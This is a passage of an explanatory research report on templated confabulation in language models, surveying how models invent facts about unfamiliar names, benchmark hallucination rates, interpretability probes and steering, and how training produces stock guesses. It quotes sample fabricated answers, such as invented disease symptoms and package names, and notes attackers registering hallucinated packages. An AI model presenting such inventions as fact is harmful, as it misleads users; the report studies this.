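# Templated confabulation in language models and what it reveals about their internal knowledge

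## What it means for a language model to make up facts about an unfamiliar name

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look things up. When someone asks about a person, place or thing that the model has no facts about, it often makes some up, such as a birthplace, a profession or a list of symptoms. A common name for this is confabulation. The made-up facts tend to follow a stock pattern for the kind of thing in the question, a tendency described as "templated confabulation". Because the model has no facts about the particular thing, the form of the answer, and sometimes its content, depends on the type of thing instead.

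Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder is not a real disease, so a model asked for its early signs can either make some up or say that it has no information. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. It listed unexplained headaches, migraines or facial pain, often with numbness, tingling or weakness in the arms or legs. It also coined an abbreviation, NOFD. The answer would pass for a handbook entry on a real neurological condition.

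The question came from a dataset of famous, unknown and made-up names in eight categories, including airports, proteins, celebrities and French words. Ardoin and colleagues sorted the answers about unknown names into confabulations, such as calling Zahir Mansour a famous pianist, and admissions of ignorance, such as saying that they know of nobody by that name. How often the model confabulated varied by category.

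In this field, an *entity* is any named person, place, work, organisation, substance or similar. An entity is *unfamiliar* to a model if the model cannot recall any facts about it. Unfamiliar entities can be invented or real, such as a village footballer who never appears in the training text. Experimenters like to use invented names because it is hard to be sure that the training text contains nothing about an obscure real one.

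Llama 3 answered here as an *ungrounded* model, using only its weights (the numbers fixed by training), with no search results or documents. A model with a search tool can look a name up instead of recalling it.

Developers build such systems in two broad stages. The first produces a *base model*, which only predicts text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were a quiz. Further training turns the base model into a *chat model*, which answers as an assistant. Developers usually teach a model to decline to answer in this second stage. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues note in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) that Google's team trained the chat version of its Gemma 2 model on examples that encourage refusals. They use the term *knowledge refusal* for a response that declines because the model lacks information, rather than because the request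 is dangerous.

### Three meanings of "confabulation"

False output is usually called "hallucination", but researchers use the word for so many kinds of error that it no longer identifies any one of them. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

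Researchers use "confabulation" in at least three senses when writing about language models, and two of them conflict, although the term was supposed to be more exact. Clinicians use it for false stories that patients with brain damage produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive.

The best-known definition of confabulation comes from a *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then draws one at random; the *random seed* is the number that fixes the draw. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with the seed. In the paper's example, a model repeatedly asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and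 sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning, false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and errors that it repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception.

Kim and colleagues define the word in almost the opposite way. They take a question that the model got wrong, ask it again under many conditions (paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different sampling settings), and label the error based on the results.

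- If any condition yields the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The knowledge was there and the model failed to use it.
- If no condition yields the correct answer but at least one yields an admission of uncertainty, the case is not a hallucination at all.
- If every condition yields a wrong answer and none yields an admission of uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

The labels depend on how many paraphrases of each question are tried. Another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of answers the model cannot retrieve. Kim and colleagues used 30 paraphrases per question in their main experiments and found that the labels settled after about ten.

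Farquhar and colleagues treat the sotorasib case as a clear example of confabulation, but it cannot count as one under the later test because some of the sampled answers are correct. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the two definitions don't come from unconnected research groups.

Ardoin and colleagues say a model confabulates when it fabricates facts about unknown entities. This definition depends on what the model is asked about rather than on how much its answers vary. This report uses the word similarly, to mean invented facts, stated as true, that fill a gap in the model's knowledge, mostly about an unfamiliar entity. The definition leaves open whether the inventions change from one attempt to the next, which experiments should determine.

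When a model is asked the same question several times, its made-up answers can keep the same form while the details change. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. In one answer it was a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway that works by inhibiting two complexes. In another it was a negative regulator of meiotic recombination that works by inhibiting an enzyme. In a third it regulated lipid metabolism, and in a fourth it regulated the cell's internal skeleton. All four answers describe a regulator, and the first two share the whole template "negative regulator of this process by inhibiting that molecule".

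Such a case can fit both of the conflicting definitions. The details are arbitrary, as Farquhar and colleagues require. If no rewording ever brought out the right function, the error would also be persistent, as Kim and colleagues require, and they allow the wording of a confabulation to vary. One question with four answers is only an illustration, and the lipid answer is close enough to the truth that the model may have held some trace of the real protein. Still, the example shows why the distinction matters in practice. Detectors that sample several answers and look for disagreement depend on the part that varies. Farquhar acknowledged in a University of Oxford announcement (2024) that the method will not catch a model that makes the same mistake every time. It would therefore miss a template with fixed content.

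### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they could decline. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, built the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure this, launching it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Many tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model loses nothing by guessing. The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers but does not penalize refusals.

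The benchmark also yields what the firm calls a hallucination rate. The definition, on the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate leaves out questions the model answers correctly. It is 0% if the model declines all the remaining questions and 100% if it gives a wrong answer to all of them. The October figures below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures are from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

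| Model | Developer | Reported | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

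A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Gemini 4 Argon guessed least, but it answered only 48% of the questions correctly, compared with 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The results page now lists a 4% hallucination rate for Carbon too, when it runs at medium effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model there, 79%, and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, meaning that it guessed on more than half of the questions it missed.

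The rates also change quickly, and not always downwards. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced the test's easiest questions and corrected faulty ones in October, which complicates the comparison, though GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

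Each model's rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so a more accurate model has a smaller and probably harder set to decline. Some wrong answers will also be misconceptions from the training text or slips about familiar entities, rather than inventions that fill a gap. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, and does not separately measure confabulation about unfamiliar names. It does show that developers have not trained the behaviour away, and that some have reduced it far more than others.

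### The parts of a model and the tools for reading them

Researchers can partly observe the calculations that determine whether a model guesses or declines. A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A common surname may be a single token, while "Neuro-Osseous" will probably take several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, each of which performs further calculations.

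Each layer reads the vector at a token, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. If the vector at some token were (2, 0, 1) and the next layer computed (0, 3, −1), the layer after that would read (2, 3, 0). After the last layer, the total at the final token of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer.

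*Attention heads*, which are components inside each layer, carry information between tokens. Ferrando and colleagues traced this process in Gemma 2 for questions about the attributes of named entities. If the question is when the basketball player LeBron James was born, heads in the early layers gather the pieces of his name into its last token. Heads in later layers then extract the relevant attribute from that token and move it to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Experimenters who want to see how a model has processed a name therefore often read the residual stream at the name's last token.

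The simplest way to read such information from the vector is with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from it. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. To build one for familiarity, an experimenter would record vectors for a few hundred famous names and a few hundred invented ones, fit the weights on half of them and test the probe on the rest. Accurate predictions on the test names would show that the vector contains information about familiarity, but not that the model uses it.

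A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does not. It learns a large set of directions, many more than the vector has numbers, and rewrites each vector **x** as a sum of a few of them:

**x** ≈ a₁**d**₁ + a₂**d**₂ + a₃**d**₃ + … + **b**

Here the **d**s are the learned directions, or *latents*, **b** is a constant vector, and each a is an *activation*, the amount of that latent in this particular **x**. Training penalises the squared difference between **x** and the reconstruction, and also the number of activations that are not zero. The second penalty makes the sum sparse, so one vector might be 5 times latent 12 plus 2 times latent 873, with every other activation at zero. To learn what latent 873 represents, researchers collect the passages on which it is active and look for what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues found latents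 in Gemma 2 that are active mostly on names the model can recall facts about, and others active mostly on names it cannot.

*Steering* tests whether a direction has any effect on what the model does. The experimenter picks a direction **d** and a strength α, and changes the residual stream while the model is running:

**x** → **x** + α**d**

With **x** = (2, 3, 0), **d** = (0, 0, 1) and α = 4, the later layers would receive (2, 3, 4). A negative α pushes the other way. The direction can be an SAE latent, or it can come from comparing the model's average activity on two sets of prompts. Ardoin and colleagues compared questions about known and unknown entities, and added the resulting vector at layer 14 of Llama 3. When steered in one direction, the model replied that Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder did not exist and appeared to be fictional. When steered in the other, it invented a new set of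 early signs: a gradual loss of movement, perception and mental ability, with changes in bone structure and body shape. The bones presumably come from "osseous", since the ordinary words in a made-up name can still supply material for the answer.

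## How stereotyped the fabrications are

The headaches and tingling limbs that Llama 3 listed for Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder would have suited almost any made-up neurological disease. Such answers can be templated in three ways. They can share a form, so that every invented scientist gets a birthplace, a doctorate and an award. They can share values, so that many of the scientists come from the same city. Different models can also make up the same things. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a model might give every scientist a birthplace but pick a new city each time.

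Few researchers have compared what a model makes up about different unfamiliar names. Most of the good measurements come from related problems, such as invented software names and characters in stories.

### Fixed forms with changing details

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The answers all had the same form because the question asked for two numbers. The example is therefore better evidence that a made-up value can vary freely than that fabrications follow a template.

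Their other example, which leaves the form of the answer more open, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. All three made one up and added a university and a year without being asked.

| Chatbot | Invented title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | *Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | *Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning* | Harvard | 2005 |
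| Llama 4 Scout | *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games* | MIT | 2007 |

The real dissertation dates from 2001. The made-up titles all suit Kalai's field, so the models had evidently learned something about him and invented the details they lacked.

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software engineering researcher who is not widely known, ran a wider test of this kind on himself. He sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to 29 models by his count (his full ranking lists 33), with random sampling switched off where possible, and checked every claim against the facts of his life. Thirteen models made no errors. The worst, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten.

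The errors fell into the slots of an academic biography: year of birth, year and place of the doctorate, supervisor, postdoctoral post and awards. Five models put Monperrus in a research group that does not exist. Each gave the group a different name, but all five names were in the same style and came with an acronym (STAMP, ASE, SOFT, SWIT and AI4SE).

The form could come from the genre, since biographies of real academics have the same slots. But the models also filled slots they had no facts for, which still needs explaining. A short biography can leave out the supervisor, but Grok 4 included one and named the wrong person.

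Length and confidence are also part of a fabrication's form. *The Character of Confabulation*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measures them with a distinction that Kopelman drew in 1987 between two kinds of confabulation in patients with Korsakoff syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent stories. Provoked ones are brief wrong answers to direct questions. The study sorts a model's answers using three measurements:

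- how uncertain the model's word-by-word predictions were, as a stand-in for confident delivery
- how much narrative the answer adds around the bare fact
- how far the confidence that the model reports exceeds its actual confidence.

The study applied these to 200 answers from a very small DeepSeek model to general-knowledge questions. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model attempted every question. It confabulated on 66% of them (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked) and got 17% right. With reasoning off, it declined to answer 69% of the questions and got 3% right. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

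Changing one setting was therefore enough to make a model that had mostly declined to answer fabricate most of the time. More than half of the fabrications were brief, which leaves little room for a stock story. But the questions were about real things, and the study did not measure whether the fabrications repeated.

### Tests on invented names

Kalai and Monperrus are real people whom the models partly knew. Invented names avoid that problem. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made nearly 10,000 for *HalluLens*. They created 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica" for a supposed animal, by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results against databases of real ones. For the other 1,950, they had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, then used a search engine to confirm that none existed.

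They asked 13 models about these names with ten different wordings, such as a request to describe the thing. Another model judged whether each answer treated the thing as real. The share of answers that did, which they call the false acceptance rate, averaged from 7% for Llama 3.1 405B to 86% for Mistral 7B across both sets of names. The models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between the two sets is still of interest.

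| Model | Mixed species and medicine names accepted | Brainstormed business, event and product names accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |

All five models accepted the mixed names about three to five times as often. One explanation is that a Latin name assembled from real parts looks like a real species name, so it prompts the usual description of a species. But the subjects also differ, which can affect the rates for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For example, the Gemma models accepted none of the invented medicines because, according to *HalluLens*, they refuse to give any medical advice.

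A project at the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany tests models on invented microbes, varying only how realistic the names are. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, by Münch, Safaei and colleagues, pairs these with a comparison set of real bacteria. *Understanding Fabrication*, a page from the same project, describes the 200 invented strain names. They range from English phrases such as "Silver Pine" and "Crimson Horizon", which no taxonomist would accept, to names such as "Luminaricella splendens", which follow every rule of bacterial naming. The project asks the same questions about each name. If fabrication rises steadily as the names become more realistic, then their resemblance to real bacterial names probably triggers it.

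Results on invented names also seem to apply to obscure real things. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, found that models behave much the same way on these concepts as on rare real ones.

Acceptance rates show when a model will make something up about a name, but not whether it makes up the same details about Penapis lusitanica as about other invented animals. Bang and colleagues scored only whether the model treated the thing as real, not what it said about it.

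### How often the same value returns

The best data on how often models repeat fabrications come from computer code. Programmers use *packages*, bundles of ready-made code that they download from public registries. When writing code, a model sometimes tells the user to install a package that does not exist. If models repeatedly invent the same name, an attacker can register it and upload malicious software under it, so security researchers have good reason to count repeats.

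In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. According to the security company Socket, they tested for repetition by taking 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and rerunning each one ten times. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the work, reports that about 45% of the invented names came back every time (Socket gives 43%). About 60% came back at least once.

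Those figures imply that roughly 40% of the names never reappeared, and that only about 15% reappeared on some attempts but not others. So an invented value can be nearly fixed or a one-off like Kalai's birthdays, and cases in between were less common. Farquhar and colleagues would not count the names that always reappeared as confabulations, because they require an answer to be arbitrary. However, Spracklen and colleagues repeated the same question each time, so their test shows that an invention can be stable for one prompt, but not that a model gives the same name in response to many prompts. The 205,474 different names suggest plenty of variety.

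A model's favourites are much more obvious when it names a person. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for biographies of fictional experts, using 30 prompts per model. Claude Sonnet 4 named the expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Aris Thorne in 93%. The favourites also come in pairs. When asked for two characters, Claude Sonnet 4 paired Elena Vasquez with Marcus Chen 23% of the time.

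The favourite name also depends on the role. Brzozowski and Chung cite a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked 100 times to name a software developer and answered Marcus Chen every time. In the expert biographies they collected themselves, the same model never used that name, and Elena Vasquez's share had dropped to 6%.

Her decline does not have to mean that the models' choices have become more varied. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured variety without relying on a list of known favourites. They calculated the chance that two characters picked at random have the same name:

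S = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of characters and cᵢ is the number who have name i. If four characters out of ten are called Elara and the other six have different names, S is (4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9), or about 13%. Across 20 models and 44,782 stories, S averaged 7.3% when the models chose names freely. When a model was given a list of banned names, it mostly replaced its old favourites with new ones. The average fell to 0.4% when the model proposed several sets of names for each story and a program steered the choice away from names already used often.

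These names all come from requested fiction, so the models were not stating anything false. They do show how narrow a model's choice can be when the prompt doesn't determine the answer. A model is in a similar position when asked where an unfamiliar violinist was born. The names also appear in documents presented as real. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of papers from two journals that do not exist. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, who was listed on 77 of them.

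### Whether different models invent the same things

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave Spracklen's prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the results can be used to compare models but not to update the repetition figures.

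The five models invented 2,282 different names, 104 of which all five produced. Churilov measured the overlap between each pair of models by dividing the number of invented names they shared by the number that either had produced. The average across pairs was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, with 344 shared names out of 1,005.

That is far more than coincidence would produce, since there are practically endless possible names. But 54 of the 104 shared names are a single character away from a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far. If so, much of the agreement comes from real packages that the models partly memorized. Models may agree less when they have memorized nothing relevant, and most of the invented names did not come up in all five models.

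Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, tested whether models agree about things that none of them could remember. They had 13 models write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of a sage in the "Zorban faith", with options such as the Eclipse of the Twin Moons and the Rising of the Blue Comet. Other models, and the writer itself in a fresh session, then answered the questions. They picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

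Agreement rose to 86% when the writer had first composed a textbook paragraph about its concept and then based the question on it, although the answering model never saw the paragraph. Option length explains some of this agreement, since in most models' paragraph-based questions the marked option was the longest of the four more than half the time. But length alone could not account for 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess the answers.

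Picking an answer from a list is easier than inventing the same answer. In a test closer to free invention, Zhou and colleagues showed four open models each question without its options and measured which of the four answers each model assigned the highest probability as a continuation. For questions written without a paragraph, this was the answer marked correct only about a third of the time. Models can recognise each other's inventions quite well without being likely to produce them unprompted.

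The agreement appears to come from the models' training text. Older models such as GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX scored close to chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as their chat versions, so training as an assistant isn't needed to produce the agreement.

Evidence from names is harder to reconcile. Brzozowski and Chung found that the favourites differ by developer: Elena Vasquez for Anthropic's models, Aris Thorne for Google's, and Elara Voss for OpenAI's. But a 2026 study by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University, reported by the technology news site 404 Media, points to shared favourites. The same 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, recurred in 20,000 stories from four organisations' models. The tasks may explain the conflict, since Brzozowski and Chung asked for biographies of experts, while Hamilton and Mimno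 asked for stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note that Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in the data used to train it after its base stage, so such habits can evidently come from assistant training too.

The biographies of Monperrus also share some errors. Two models gave his year of birth as 1978 instead of 1981. Three dated his doctorate to 2007 and two to 2009. He received it in 2008, so those dates look more like slightly wrong memories than stock values. Three models also credited him with a European Research Council grant that he never received. The grant is more likely to be a stock value, because it is a typical honour for a successful European academic.

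### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a model's inventions depend on the type of an unfamiliar entity alone. Such a test needs many invented names of one type and many answers about each, with random sampling switched on. An experimenter might ask for the birthplaces of 100 invented violinists, 20 times each, and then work out two probabilities:

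- W, the chance that two answers about the same violinist agree
- A, the chance that two answers about different violinists agree.

Suppose the model draws every answer from the same distribution, naming Vienna 40% of the time and six other cities 10% each. Two answers then agree with probability 0.4² + 6 × 0.1² = 0.22, whether they are about one violinist or two, so W and A are both 0.22. A model that guesses blindly uses the same distribution for every unfamiliar input, and the next section explains why training favours this. Now suppose the model always gives the same city for a given violinist, but chooses cities across violinists in the same proportions as before. W rises to 1, while A stays at about 0.22. The gap between W and A shows how much the answer depends on the particular name, and A alone shows how strongly the model favours certain values for the type.

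Existing studies give a figure like W or one like A, but not both. The package study reran identical prompts, so its figure resembles W. The studies of fictional characters give a figure closer to A.

The experiment also needs real, well-known violinists for comparison. For them, W should be close to 1, and A measures how often real violinists share a birthplace. If that figure were 0.20, then 0.22 for the invented violinists would hardly count as stereotyped. The invented names should all come from a single language, because otherwise the model could guess a country from the spelling, which would push W above A even if it knew nothing about the person.

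The closest existing measurement is in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which had eight models introduce themselves three times in each of many assigned personas. It calculated how much of the variation in wording came from differences between personas rather than from random sampling. Averaged over seven features, such as vocabulary, hedging and length, the share ranged from 17% to 51% across models. For invented violinists, a share near zero would mean that the name made no difference. However, the models were given descriptions of the personas, and the features measure style rather than facts, so these percentages cannot replace the missing test.

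## Why training produces a stock answer for unfamiliar inputs

When a language model has no facts about a violinist, it still has to give a probability to every word that could follow "She was born in". Training favours giving each city a probability equal to the share of violinists born there. This is the *blind guess*, the single response distribution that does best on average when used for all unfamiliar inputs.

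### The best prediction without any facts

Training scores each of a base model's predictions by its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose the training text includes thousands of short biographies of people it never mentions again. Of these people, 40% are footballers, 35% are politicians and 25% are musicians, and their names give no hint of which. The model reads "Tomas Arvelo was a" and must divide its probability among the three words. If it gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃, its average loss over all such biographies is

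loss = −(0.40 ln q₁ + 0.35 ln q₂ + 0.25 ln q₃)

| Footballer | Politician | Musician | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.081 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.201 |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.840 |

The model gets the lowest loss by giving each profession a probability equal to its true share. Giving "footballer" a very high probability is much worse, because the loss is large whenever the person has another profession. Predicting "I don't know" would not help either, since biographers state a profession and almost never write that they don't know it.

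The answer a user sees depends on how the software picks words. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, it will call Arvelo a footballer on 40% of attempts, and two attempts will agree 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5% of the time. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "footballer" every time, about every unfamiliar person. A made-up fact that appears on every attempt may therefore result from only a small preference.

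Each word the model writes also constrains the next. After "footballer", the likely continuations are a position, a club and some dates, so the rest of the biography follows the usual pattern for footballers. Clues in the prompt also narrow the guess. A Portuguese-looking surname makes Lisbon and São Paulo more likely, and a name ending in "Disorder" does the same for symptoms. The "type" behind a templated answer is whatever the model can infer from the prompt, so it can be much narrower than "person" or "disease".

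### Group statistics come before individual facts

The example assumes that a model learns the shares. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed this in small models that they trained from scratch on synthetic biographies. Each imaginary person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and current city. Because the researchers had generated the people, they could calculate the lowest loss that a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals, which they call the "no knowledge baseline". In the example above, this baseline is 1.081.

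Very early in training, the loss fell to this baseline. By then the models had learned how common each attribute value was, but nothing about which person had which value. The loss then stayed flat for a long time, and fell again as the models began to link names to attributes. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others, as they do in real text.

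The plateau seems to result from what the model's attention heads attend to. Early in training, a model predicting a birthplace relies mostly on the words that show what kind of answer is needed, such as "is a native of", and little on the person's name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training new models with attention patterns copied from different stages of an earlier run. The plateau disappeared when the patterns came from after the plateau in the earlier run. Patterns from the very beginning of training made learning slower than patterns from an untrained network did. So these models make the blind guess before they have developed a way to look up a name.

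A result from Zucchet and colleagues complicates this. When they tested the trained models on people who were not in the data, the models did worse than the baseline that a perfect blind guesser would achieve. They gave confident wrong answers, though with less confidence than for people they had seen, and began doing so when they began learning real facts. Training had not penalised such answers, since every name in the training data belonged to someone the models were supposed to learn about.

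In the violinist test from the previous section, such a model might give each invented violinist her own city and repeat it each time it is asked. The answer would still have a stock form, but its details would depend more on the name. Real training text should counteract this overconfidence because it includes many people who appear only once. These people are effectively strangers to the model when it reads about them, so being overconfident about strangers raises its loss. It is unknown how far the two effects cancel out in a large model.

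### Older models repeated themselves

A model has to be fairly good at predicting text before it can produce a convincing stock answer. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied what weaker models did instead, by giving open models prompts such as the start of a list of 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. In the Pythia family, models with fewer than a billion weights invented about 15% of their answers and often repeated earlier ones. Larger models repeated themselves less and invented over 30% of their answers. None of the Pythia models abstained.

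The same shift occurred during the training of a single model. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights mostly repeated itself, and with more training it produced both more correct answers and more invented ones. Training as an assistant usually had a similar effect. Sampling words at random, a standard way to reduce repetition, did too. Within a single long answer, the models moved in the opposite direction, from correct facts to inventions, then to rewording what they had already written, and finally to exact repetition.

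Ivgi and colleagues use the term "fallback behaviors" for what a model does when it lacks the knowledge to continue. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because they asked for 25 items even when fewer existed, and most of the models had little or no training in declining to answer. Llama 3 70B, one of the stronger models they tested, already tended to stop early or change the subject. But the results still show that fabrication was partly a by-product of progress, since a model that can only repeat itself cannot invent plausible items.

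### How finetuning changes the guess

*Finetuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as the training that produces a chat model. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave the founding account of how it affects fabrication in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that when a finetuned model is asked an unfamiliar question, it defaults to the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar questions in its finetuning data.

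The reasoning starts from what is easy to learn. If the base model already links a question to its answer, finetuning only has to bring the answer out. If there is no link, learning that one answer is hard, but the model can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and colleagues define the result as

P_unf(y) = arg min over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over all (xᵢ, sᵢ) in D_unf

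Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar finetuning examples, xᵢ is a question, sᵢ is its target answer or reward, and L is the loss. "arg min" means the distribution that minimizes the total loss. P(y) does not depend on x, so the guess is the same for every question. When L is log loss, the best P(y) gives each answer a probability equal to its share of D_unf. For the biographies above, those probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%.

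To test the idea, they finetuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, changing only how they labelled the unfamiliar examples. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and TriviaQA, which asks for short free-form answers. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they showed the base model a few solved examples and then the question. On MMLU, they recorded how little probability it gave to the right letter. On TriviaQA, they counted how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

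One experiment on MMLU finetuned a model on each of two datasets. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, only the familiar questions had evenly spread answers, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards 25% for each letter, while the second's drifted towards 50% B and 50% C, even when the right answer was A or D.

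For TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling.

| Labels in the finetuning data | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, picked at random | A mix of answers and "I don't know", in the same proportions as for familiar questions |

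The random labels are an important control. Both models trained to abstain saw the same number of "I don't know" examples, but only the one whose examples were for unfamiliar questions learned when to give that answer.

They then switched to *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn more reward. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. On MMLU, a random guess among four letters therefore averages

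¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

When abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed at random on unfamiliar questions. It increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0, which made guessing the worse choice. The same happened on TriviaQA. The blind guess is thus whatever response scores best on average when the model cannot tell the questions apart, and it can be an admission of ignorance or an invented answer. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and used it to build "conservative" ones that avoid overrating unfamiliar claims.

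The evidence is strongest for multiple-choice letters, where the model's whole distribution over answers can be measured. On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues sorted the answers into right, wrong and "I don't know". This shows when the model makes something up, but not whether its made-up answers follow the distribution of answers in the finetuning data. For longer text, they report that a model finetuned on plot summaries gave about as much detail for obscure titles as for famous ones, but more of it was false. It described *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, as being about a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model learned how much detail to give from the finetuning examples, and the words "Sam" and "Friends" presumably suggested the content.

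Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers only completely unfamiliar questions, and that many real questions are partly familiar. For example, when chatbots invented a dissertation title for Adam Tauman Kalai, they got his field right.

### Lost facts and borrowed facts

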